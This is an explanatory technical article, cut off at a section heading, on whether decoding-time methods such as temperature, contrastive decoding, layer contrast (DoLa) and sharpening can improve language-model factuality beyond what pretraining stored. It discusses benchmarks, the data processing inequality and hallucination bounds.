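# Whether decoding-time interventions can improve factuality beyond what pretraining stored

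## What does it mean for a language model to store a fact, and what can decoding change?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into an answer, and a decoding-time intervention is any change to how a model with fixed weights produces its answer. Several such interventions have raised scores on tests of truthfulness, but researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean. Some think decoding can only sharpen, suppress or withhold what the model already learned. Others think models learn many facts that they fail to state, and that better decoding can recover them. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers who hold them are often addressing different questions.

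### From a question to an answer

Take the question "What is the capital of Washington State?" The answer is Olympia, though Seattle is the bigger and better-known city.

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then recomputes these lists in turn, using the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The intermediate results are called activations. A new question produces new activations but does not change the weights. As an example of scale, Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) cites Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and other trained numbers and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text.

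Most of what the weights hold comes from pretraining. Developers have the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After an error, they adjust the weights to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. A sentence that names Olympia as Washington's state capital therefore changes the weights slightly, and after enough such changes the model has stored the fact as a by-product of learning to predict. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then usually tune to follow instructions, match human preferences, and reason through problems with checkable answers. Tuning can add facts too, but the survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes factual knowledge as mostly a product of pretraining and instruction tuning as mainly a way to improve how models follow instructions.

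After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The table below uses the numbers from a four-word example by Jurafsky and Martin, but replaces the words with cities and treats each city as one token.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability, τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
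|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | .95 |
| Olympia | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | .05 |
| Spokane | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | 0 |
| Tacoma | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it gives Seattle every time. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability and would give Olympia about one time in three. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between candidates, which here lowers Olympia's probability from .33 to .05. No positive temperature changes the order of the candidates, so none can make Olympia the greedy answer. Changing the order would require some further source of numbers to adjust the two cities' logits by different amounts.

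The model's own layers may be such a source. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) illustrates its method with the same question. The method applies the model's final prediction step to the output of an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the network would have made had it stopped there. In the illustration, Seattle has a similar probability at every layer, while Olympia's probability rises in the later layers. Subtracting the early prediction from the late one therefore favours Olympia.

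### Stored facts and expressed facts

There is no agreed definition of knowing for language models, so narrower terms are useful. A stored fact is one that some test can recover from the model's weights, whether or not the model outputs it when asked. An expressed fact is one that the model outputs in response to an ordinary question under ordinary decoding. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Washington State is Seattle. The error is a storage failure if the correct answer, Olympia, is not stored in the weights, and a recall failure if it is.

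Benchmarks score storage failures and recall failures the same way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to name Oasis may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it in only one direction, so that it can answer where Oasis first played but not who first played there. A storage failure calls for more training data or a larger model, while a recall failure might be fixed with far fewer resources.

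A single generated answer is a poor test of whether a model has stored a fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that the answer can change with the wording of the question or the decoding strategy. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can also produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one more probability overall. The answer can also depend on the surrounding task. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) put the same factual questions to 16 models, once alone and once inside a longer request, and found systematic mismatches. For example, a model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong when writing about his life.

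Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has stored a fact by showing it the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer, and asking it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question. They sample eight responses to each task and count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses are correct on at least one task. They count the model as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of their ordinary questions, two in each direction. The second test is stricter because reliable recall should survive a change of wording or direction, whereas success on one task is enough to show that the fact is stored. By this measure, the strongest models in their study stored nearly all the facts but could not recall a quarter or more of them when they answered without thinking first.

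The *Inside-Out* test looks at rankings instead. It pairs each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and asks how often a scoring method puts the correct one higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

With the probabilities in the table, Olympia ranks above Spokane and Tacoma but below Seattle, so K is 2/3. The answers can also be scored with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. If a probe ranked Olympia above all three rivals, K would be 1. Gekhman and colleagues treat it as evidence of hidden knowledge when K is consistently higher with the probe than with the output probabilities across a set of facts. They require that the probe's training data exclude the facts being tested, since otherwise the probe could supply the answers itself.

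Both tests can be wrong. A passage can give its answer away, so Calderon and colleagues screened out guessable facts. They also acknowledge that their tasks may miss some facts that a model has encoded. This second weakness is the bigger problem here because, although a good test can show that a fact is in the weights, a model that fails the test may still have the fact stored.

Much of the dispute confuses improving factuality beyond what the model normally says with improving it beyond what pretraining stored. Evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second. If layer contrast changes a model's answer from Seattle to Olympia, the model gives an answer it would not otherwise have given, but the signal for Olympia came from its own upper layers, so the fact was probably stored all along. To support the stronger claim, an experimenter would have to show that every reasonable storage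 test had failed to find the fact beforehand and that nothing outside the model supplied it. This would be hard to show, and a procedure that works only on fixed weights has no obvious source of new facts. Chuang and colleagues claim only to surface knowledge already embedded in the model, so the objection that decoding cannot add facts does not contradict them.

Calderon and colleagues found that some facts failed their storage test, but the model answered correctly when it could think first. The model may have inferred these facts from others it had stored or made an educated guess, or the facts may have been stored but missed by the test. Whether an inferred answer goes beyond storage depends on whether the consequences of stored facts count as stored, which is partly a matter of definition.

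### What an intervention can do to a fact

Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods that act at answer time, separate those that work token by token, usually on logits or probabilities, from those that work on partial or whole sequences. Most of the methods that matter for factuality belong to a few families:

- Logit arithmetic adds and subtracts the logits of several models or layers before choosing a token.
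- Contrast is the best-known form of it. Contrastive decoding chooses tokens that a stronger model favours more than a weaker one does, and layer-contrastive decoding makes the same comparison between a late and an early layer of one model.
- Steering changes the model's activations while it writes.
- Sampling with selection draws many answers and uses a vote, a probe or some other scorer to pick one.
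- Thinking has the model generate text before its final answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that this helps even on simple factual questions that need no step-by-step reasoning.

Decoding methods can affect a fact in five ways. One method can have several of these effects on different questions, so knowing its family is not enough to tell how it will affect a given fact.

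| Effect | What happens | In the Washington State example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen | A correct answer that already leads gains probability | Olympia is ahead and moves further ahead |
| Suppress | A wrong answer loses probability | Seattle drops, whatever replaces it |
| Abstain | The model declines to answer | "I don't know" |
| Recover | A stored fact that ordinary decoding misses becomes the answer | Olympia overtakes Seattle on evidence from inside the model |
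| Import | A fact enters from outside the base model | A second model, labelled data or a document supplies Olympia |

Suppression and recovery are easy to confuse. In the earlier example, lowering Seattle's probability produces the right answer only because Olympia was second. If Spokane had been second, the same change would have produced another wrong answer. Sharpening makes correct answers more frequent under random sampling but cannot change a one-token answer under greedy decoding, because the correct token already has the highest probability. Import is the hardest to spot because a contrast between two models, or a probe trained on labelled data, can bring in outside information even when the model is given no document.

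### What the benchmarks test

Many of the best-known decoding experiments use *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Some people would answer each question wrongly because of a misconception. The benchmark targets what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. For example, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues tested questions on that model and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them.

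Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes even when the model could have given the right answer. A model that said nothing else would get a perfect truthfulness score, so they also score whether an answer is informative. Many later papers report the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

Three other benchmarks are closer to plain recall. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected about 95,000 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, such as which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign (*The Guns of Navarone*). They supplied documents with the questions to test reading comprehension. Researchers now often leave the documents out, so the model has to answer from its weights. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses TriviaQA this way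 to study thinking, and *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses it to check whether an intervention helps or harms factual reliability.

SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is harder. It has 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, and includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified* after finding wrong labels, redundant questions and a skew towards some topics.

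EntityQuestions is the most mechanically built of the three. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, filled templates such as "What is the capital of [E]?" with facts from 24 relations in the Wikidata database. They built it to test document search, but its uniform questions also suit studies of fact storage, and the *Inside-Out* experiments use four of its relations.

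Wei and colleagues call TriviaQA saturated, which is fair for the largest models but less so for the small open models common in decoding research. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reports TriviaQA scores under greedy decoding of about 63% for an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These scores are low enough for an intervention to show an effect.

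A gain on TruthfulQA need not carry over to any of these, partly because it can come from abstention. In the *DoLa* experiments, contrastive decoding raised the truthfulness of the base model LLaMA-33B from 62.5% to 81.5%, but refusals also rose from 38.1% to 62.7%, and informative answers fell from 69.0% to 45.0%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 5 points, from 31.7% to 36.7%.

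Whether suppressing a wrong answer helps also depends on the question. On TruthfulQA, suppressing the myth is often enough, because a plain true statement such as "the mirror breaks" counts as correct. On SimpleQA, suppressing a wrong name leads to another wrong name unless the model rates the right one nearly as likely. A prompt can also suit a particular benchmark. When Sun told a tuned Llama model to act as a fact-checker and weigh common beliefs, its score for true and informative answers rose from 61.1% to 80.2%. Such an instruction helps a model avoid misconceptions but doesn't help it name the winner of an obscure award.

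The effect of model size also suggests that the benchmarks measure different things. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA. Wei and colleagues found the opposite pattern on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6%.

A model can raise its F-score on SimpleQA, a recall benchmark, by declining questions it would have got wrong. The F-score combines the share of all questions the model answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and gets 40 right, and an intervention then makes it decline 30 of the 60 it got wrong. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 40% to 57% and its F-score from 40 to about 47, though it still states the same 40 facts. The share correct out of all questions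 stays at 40%, so it is a better measure of recall.

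## Why might decoding be unable to add facts?

The formal argument starts from the data processing inequality, the basic theorem in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. This limits what decoding can do in language models, though the limit is narrower than "decoding cannot add facts" suggests.

### The data processing argument

Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a little-known painter. Let x be the question, F the correct date, W the model's weights and Y its answer. Let R be the random numbers used in sampling, and θ everything else the intervention adds, such as a temperature setting, a probe or a second model.

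Entropy measures uncertainty about the date:

H(F | x) = −Σ P(f | x) log₂ P(f | x)

The sum runs over all possible dates f. If all 365 are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing something else, here the answer, reduces that uncertainty:

I(F; Y | x) = H(F | x) − H(F | Y, x)

It is zero if the answer does not vary with the date, and 8.5 bits if the answer always reveals the date.

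This works only if both the date and the weights are random variables. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) holds the trained weights fixed, so in its proof the model's output is independent of the correct output given the prompt, whether the model is good or bad. To talk about stored facts, we have to imagine many possible worlds in which the painter was born on different dates. The training text differs between these worlds, and the trained weights may differ too. I(F; W | x) measures how much the weights reveal about the date in their own world.

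The answer is a function of x, W, θ and R. Given x, W and θ, only R can still change the answer, and R is independent of the date, so I(F; Y | W, θ, x) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information splits what W, θ and Y jointly reveal about F in two ways:

I(F; W, θ | x) + I(F; Y | W, θ, x) = I(F; Y | x) + I(F; W, θ | Y, x)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore:

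I(F; Y | x) ≤ I(F; W, θ | x)

If θ adds no information about the date beyond what W contains, the right-hand side reduces to I(F; W | x). Then no method of choosing tokens, combining layers or voting over samples can produce an answer with more information about the date than the weights contain. The table shows this for three cases. Its last column assumes the best possible decoder, which always outputs the most probable date given everything in the weights.

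| What the weights reveal | I(F; W \| x) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the date | 0 bits | 1/365, or 0.3% |
| The month only | 3.6 bits | 12/365, or 3.3% |
| The exact date | 8.5 bits | 100% |

### What the bound allows

The inequality limits information but not accuracy. Even in the top row, a guess is right once in 365 tries, and on other tests accuracy can rise a lot with no information. For example, if the correct answer is "yes" for 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "no" scores 40%, and an intervention that makes it always answer "yes" raises the score to 60%. The mutual information between the model's answers and the correct ones is zero both before and after, because the model gives the same answer to every question.

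The inequality also allows a model to give facts that follow from those it has stored. Suppose the training text never gives the painter's birthday but includes the fact that she was born a week after her brother's birthday, 7 October. Weights that store both facts already determine the date, so a model that combines them can answer 14 October without having seen that date next to her name.

Mutual information ignores how much computation such a step takes. Weights that held the product of two enormous primes would carry full information about both primes, though no practical decoder could extract them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measures of information for an observer with limited computing power, under which computation can create information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) keeps the standard measure but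 calls the inequality "not a method-selection theorem", since extra computation can improve access to information without exceeding the bound. The bound is therefore looser than a limit based on stored facts, because a fact counts as stored only if some actual test can recover it.

The bound still allows a model's ordinary answer to leave some of the information in the weights unused. Information can be lost between the last activations and the logits, and again between the logits and the chosen token. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a two-class example in which a model always outputs class zero, even though the second logit determines the correct class exactly. A probe on the activations would also get these cases right, so a probe that beats the model's answer does not prove that the logits lost anything. Showing such a loss requires comparing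 the probe with an equally good decoder of the logits on the same questions. For factuality, that comparison would indicate whether logit arithmetic could be enough or whether a method has to read the activations.

The most important exception is θ. Its contribution is the second term in

I(F; W, θ | x) = I(F; W | x) + I(F; θ | W, x)

and when that term is positive, the weights of the base model no longer set the limit. A retrieved document that states the birthday can supply all 8.5 bits. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about prompts: adding context that was missing can raise the ceiling on the information in an answer but cannot lower it. A second model can supply the date if its own training text contained it. So can a person who holds the answer key and picks the correct response out of 50 samples, because that choice depends on the fact.

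How much factual information labelled data can add to a decoding method depends on what researchers fit to the data. If they use labelled questions to choose one of 16 layers for a contrast, the choice conveys at most 4 bits (log₂ 16) in total, less than half of what is needed to specify one person's birthday. That is too little to explain a large gain across hundreds of unrelated questions. But a probe with thousands of trained weights could store many answers.

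### The information conservation claim

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) argues for a much broader limit. It models answering as an auction in which parts of the network, such as attention heads, bid with the knowledge they hold. It argues that no such mechanism can at once be truthful, conserve information, reveal all relevant knowledge and give the best answer that knowledge permits. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem, a result about which payments make honest bidding the best strategy.

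One of the two meanings of "conservation" here is that reasoning with unlimited computation creates no new information. Karpowicz includes this in the definition of reasoning instead of deriving it. A later version offers a proof, but it assumes that two bodies of knowledge with the same consequences carry the same amount of information, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

The other meaning is that the payments in the auction add up to zero. The paper's proof is meant to show that an answer under this rule cannot go beyond the available knowledge, but it establishes the much stronger claim that the answer holds exactly as much information as the question. The proof treats each part's contribution as zero or positive, so contributions that add up to zero must all be zero. A model that replied "Olympia" from its weights would break the rule, so the rule describes ordinary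 recall poorly and is even less suitable as a limit on decoding.

The auction model also assumes that the parts hold independent knowledge, but attention heads read from and write to shared activations. Karpowicz acknowledges this idealisation and argues that dependence would make the problem worse. The claim is sound in holding that computation can make implicit information usable without adding to it, but this already follows from the data processing inequality.

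### Sharpening: better answers without new information

If a model's ordinary answer can fall short of what its weights contain, there must be some way to close the gap. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information by training on its own outputs, and explain the gains from doing so as computational. Models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so a good answer may be available but expensive to find. They define sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards the answers it scores most highly itself:

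π̂(x) ≈ argmax over y of r_self(y | x; π_base)

Here π_base is the model before sharpening (in their experiments, usually one that had already been tuned), π̂ is the sharpened model, and r_self is the score, or self-reward. Their theory mostly uses the simplest score, the log-probability the model gives the whole answer. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the original model's most probable answer.

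Greedy decoding can miss the model's likeliest answer because it selects one token at a time. Suppose the model gives a painter's birth month as March with 40% probability and October with 35%, and divides the remaining 25% among the other months. It then spreads its probability evenly over 31 days after "March", but gives the 14th a probability of 80% after "October". Greedy decoding starts with March and ends on a date with a probability of 1.3%, although 14 October has 28%. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is certain to find the likeliest answer only if that answer has more than half the probability.

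Lowering the temperature does not solve this. At τ = 0.5, 14 October rises to about 42%, but March as a whole rises to 55%, and at still lower temperatures the model almost always picks March. Squaring the probability of each complete date and rescaling would instead raise 14 October to about 93%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes recent methods that sample from such powers of a model's distribution, though even the faster approximations need substantially more computation than ordinary sampling.

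A simpler method is to draw several complete answers and keep the likeliest. Ten draws include 14 October at least once 96% of the time. If it had a probability of only 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. This dependence on how much probability the target answer already has is called coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it by

C_cov = E[1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)]

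where y*(x) is the likeliest answer and the average runs over questions. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns to sharpen a model from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with C_cov. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can escape this when the class of models has helpful extra structure.

The main limit of sharpening by likelihood is that the likeliest answer has to be correct, which the theory assumes but does not prove. If the painter was actually born on 3 March, the same procedure makes a wrong date more frequent. It would also have pushed the model further towards Seattle in the earlier Washington State example. Sharpening is poorly suited to common misconceptions, because the model may well rate the popular falsehood highest.

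Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that the assumption often holds for reasoning. They tested seven models on mathematics, logic and three multiple-choice science exams, but not on open-ended recall. For each question they drew up to 50 responses and kept the most likely one. This beat a single random sample for every pairing of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one task but not on all. Gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples, and accuracy sometimes fell as the number grew, either because the model was weak or because the most likely responses were too short to contain the necessary reasoning. With 50 samples, most pairings produced at least one correct answer for most questions, but random guessing would do the same on a four-option exam.

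Judging their own answers seems to help models less with facts than with mathematics. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the generation-verification gap as the gain in average score when a model reweights its own answers by its own judgement of them. They sampled 128 responses per question from base models. The larger models showed gains in mathematics, but most models showed none on information retrieval tasks. A likely reason is that a model can check an equation by working through it, but checking a birthday takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

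Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show in *The Future of Facts* that models can learn to recognise a correct answer before they can produce it. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using ten paraphrased sentences for each. At some stages, the models verified answers well above chance while producing almost nothing correct. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than verification. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. When the training data covers a fact too little, neither ability appears. With more coverage, verification comes first, and with enough, the two converge. A model's judgement of its own answers could therefore help with facts that have intermediate coverage, and Song and colleagues may have had few questions about such facts.

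Verification has its own weakness. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A good verification score can also sound more useful than it is. A verifier that accepts the right birthday 90% of the time and rejects each wrong one 90% of the time would accept about 36 wrong dates if run over all 365. Picking at random from the accepted dates would then give the right answer only about 2.5% of the time. The verifier becomes useful when the model's own samples have already narrowed the field to a few candidates, so its usefulness again depends on coverage.

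Sharpening can reduce that coverage. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks for AI agents. The base models succeeded far less often on a single try, but given enough tries they often solved more of the tasks. If the same happens with facts, a correct date that the base model ranks second will appear in fewer samples after sharpening, and a better verifier will have fewer correct answers to select.

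### Facts that appear once in training

Sharpening cannot recover a fact that the weights don't store. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how often a model will make something up in such cases. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, that can't be inferred from patterns in the data. They start from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. For example, if 200,000 out of a million training statements about birthdays each give a person's birthday that no other statement gives, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will give birthdays missing from the training text.

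A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match real frequencies. It has to give all the unseen statements together about 20% of its probability, but it has no means of telling which of them are true. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Hence the bound:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small correction terms

The bound holds with high probability under strong conditions: the training text contains no errors and at most one such fact per document, false statements far outnumber true ones, and all unseen statements are alike in their chance of being true and in their expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the frequency condition, the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

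The errors the bound predicts are storage failures. The bound uses once-mentioned facts only to estimate how many facts the text left out, so it would still apply to a model that had memorised every one of them. It does not imply that models get those facts wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They show that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which its own probabilities misclassify statements in an even mix of valid ones and errors. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%, this leads to

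error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question. For birthdays m is 364. If s is 20% and calibration is perfect, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 7.7%, while 100 million guarantee 18%.

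Calibration is the condition that decoding can break. Pretraining encourages calibration, because a model that is miscalibrated in the relevant sense could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities, but the final system doesn't have to stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, and they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

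Suppose a calibrated model has no information about the painter's birthday. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 30% and spreads the other 70% evenly over the 365 dates. Random sampling then produces a wrong date about 70% of the time. Choosing the most likely complete reply always produces "I don't know", which reduces the error rate to zero but also removes the 0.2% chance of a correct date. Abstention can therefore remove the errors these theorems predict, but it doesn't supply any of the missing birthdays.

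The theorems are less restrictive for facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a pretrained model to get these wrong, or to get wrong facts that follow from rules, as in arithmetic. Their example is references to books and articles, which models have often invented even though real ones usually appear in several places. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, which would mean the model failed to store the facts despite the repetition. The model could also have stored them but failed to recall them, which better decoding might fix. How often a fact appeared in training is not enough to show which failure occurred.

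## What does contrastive decoding do to the probability of a correct answer?

Contrastive decoding compares a model's predictions with those of a weaker model to bring out facts that the stronger model has stored but ranks below a wrong answer. The reasoning is that both models assign high probability to answers that merely sound likely, but only the stronger one has learned many of the facts. Tokens that are more probable under the stronger model than under the weaker one should therefore be true more often. The arithmetic only partly supports this. On plain recall, most experiments have found small gains, but the best-known test of two separate models found a loss.

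### The contrastive rule

Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022 to make long generated passages less generic and repetitive. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, tested it with two sizes of GPT-2 on news articles, Wikipedia text and stories. They measured diversity, coherence and resemblance to human writing, but not factual accuracy.

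O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a version of the rule that is easier to analyse. If z_s(v) and z_w(v) are the logits that the stronger and weaker models give to token v, the new logit is

z(v) = (1 + β) z_s(v) − β z_w(v)

where β sets the strength of the contrast. Within one model, a token's logit differs from the logarithm of its probability by a constant that is the same for every token. The constants cancel when the softmax turns the new logits into probabilities, which leaves

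p(v) ∝ p_s(v) × (p_s(v) / p_w(v))^β

The rule starts with each token's probability under the stronger model, raises or lowers it according to the ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker model's, and rescales the results to add up to one. When β = 0, the stronger model's probabilities are unchanged. As β grows, the ratio matters more, and in the limit the rule picks the token with the highest ratio. That limit is the original rule of Li and colleagues, apart from a temperature setting on the weaker model. Some researchers read the rule as extrapolation towards a larger model, because it continues the change from the weaker model to the stronger one a little further.

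The ratio alone would be a poor guide. A nonsense token with a probability of one in a million under the stronger model and one in a billion under the weaker has a ratio of 1,000. Both versions of the rule therefore begin with a mask, which removes every token v for which

p_s(v) < α × (the highest probability under the stronger model)

The usual value of α is 0.1. At this value, the mask also prevents the contrast from changing confident predictions. If the top token has a probability above 1/1.1, or about 91%, all the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that, so the mask removes them all.

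### Three worked cases

This table uses invented numbers, with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Each answer is one token, and tokens not shown are left out of the calculation. The questions ask for the capitals of Washington State, France and Australia.

| Case | Answer | p_s | p_w | Ratio | Score before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seattle | .50 | .60 | 0.83 | .46 |
| A | Olympia (correct) | .35 | .10 | 3.5 | .65 |
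| B | Paris (correct) | .60 | .60 | 1 | .60 |
| B | Lyon | .20 | .02 | 10 | .63 |
| C | Sydney | .50 | .50 | 1 | .50 |
| C | Canberra (correct) | .03 | .0001 | 300 | removed by the mask |

In case A the method works as intended. Both models give Seattle the highest probability, but the stronger model gives Olympia a much higher probability than the weaker one does, so the contrast moves Olympia into first place.

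In case B, the same arithmetic replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Both models give Paris the same high probability, so its ratio is 1 and it gains nothing. The stronger model gives Lyon a low probability, but the weaker model's is ten times lower, and that ratio of 10 is just enough to put Lyon ahead.

In case C the mask removes the correct answer, since Canberra's probability of .03 is below the cut-off of .05. Without the mask, Canberra would have scored .52 and ranked above Sydney. A lower α would keep such answers, but it would also let in more of the unlikely tokens the mask is meant to exclude.

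For two tokens that survive the mask, the runner-up overtakes the leader when

p_w(leader) / p_w(runner-up) > [p_s(leader) / p_s(runner-up)]^((1 + β)/β)

With β = 0.5, the exponent is 3. Under the stronger model, Seattle is 1.43 times as likely as Olympia. That ratio cubed is 2.9, which is less than the weaker model's ratio of 6, so Olympia moves ahead. Paris is 3 times as likely as Lyon under the stronger model, and 3 cubed is 27, which is less than the weaker model's ratio of 30, so Lyon moves ahead too. The inequality doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the rule improves factuality only where the tokens that gain most from the weaker model to the stronger one are usually correct.

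This is least likely for well-known facts. No probability exceeds 1, so a token's ratio is at most 1/p_w. Paris, which already has .60 under the weaker model, could gain a factor of at most 1.3 at β = 0.5, however high its probability under the stronger model. Lyon could gain a factor of up to 7. When only the stronger model has learned a fact, the correct answer can gain more because its probability under the weaker model is low. Contrast therefore suits facts that the weaker model hasn't learned and whose correct answer already has at least a tenth of the probability of the stronger model's top answer.

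### Contrasting the layers of one model

DoLa, the method of Chuang and colleagues, makes the comparison inside a single model. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. The model computes its final next-token distribution, q_N, as usual.
2. The same final prediction step turns the activations of each candidate early layer j into a distribution q_j.
3. DoLa measures the distance between q_N and each q_j, and selects the layer M with the largest distance.
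4. Each token that passes the mask gets the score log(q_N / q_M), and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

The distance in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(q_N, q_j) = ½ Σ q_N log(q_N / m) + ½ Σ q_j log(q_j / m), where m = (q_N + q_j)/2

The divergence between two layers' next-token distributions is zero when they are identical and largest when they have no token in common. Chuang and colleagues choose the layer whose distribution diverges most from the final layer's, because the model must have changed its prediction substantially after that point, possibly by drawing on facts. They measured the divergence in LLaMA-7B as it named the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. It stayed high into the upper layers for the tokens of "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but was already small by the middle of the network for words such as "was" and words copied from the question.

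Chuang and colleagues divide the model's layers into two to four blocks and use labelled validation questions to choose one block for each task, so DoLa searches only the layers in that block. They chose the top block for TruthfulQA and the bottom block for reasoning tasks. Choosing among so few blocks adds practically no facts. They also acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation the model learned in training.

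The score in step 4 is the pure ratio, as in the rule of Li and colleagues. If the weaker model's numbers in the table came from an early layer, DoLa would give Olympia 81% of its combined probability with Seattle, and Lyon 91% of its combined probability with Paris. DoLa therefore changes the probabilities more than the rule with β = 0.5 does, provided the early layer distinguishes between the candidates. If the early layer gives every token the same probability, the score is log q_N plus a constant, and DoLa returns the ordinary greedy answer.

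Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found that a newer model comes close to this extreme. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model, on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, and the entropy of its predictions averaged 1.37 at the final layer and 11.75 at the early layer that DoLa selected. A uniform distribution over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. On average, fewer than one of the final layer's top 25 tokens was also in the early layer's top 25.

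DoLa's choice of layer also varies less than its design suggests. In tests by Yu and colleagues on TruthfulQA, it always selected layer 16 when the candidates were layers 16 to 31, and always layer 0 when they were layers 0 to 15. Predictions tend to move steadily towards the final layer's, so the earliest candidate usually differs most from it. Chuang and colleagues had found more variety in LLaMA-7B, where the layer that differed most when the next token was part of a name was layer 0 in 36% of cases and layer 30 in 25%. The original method may therefore suit the models it was designed on better than later ones.

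### Finding a better weaker side

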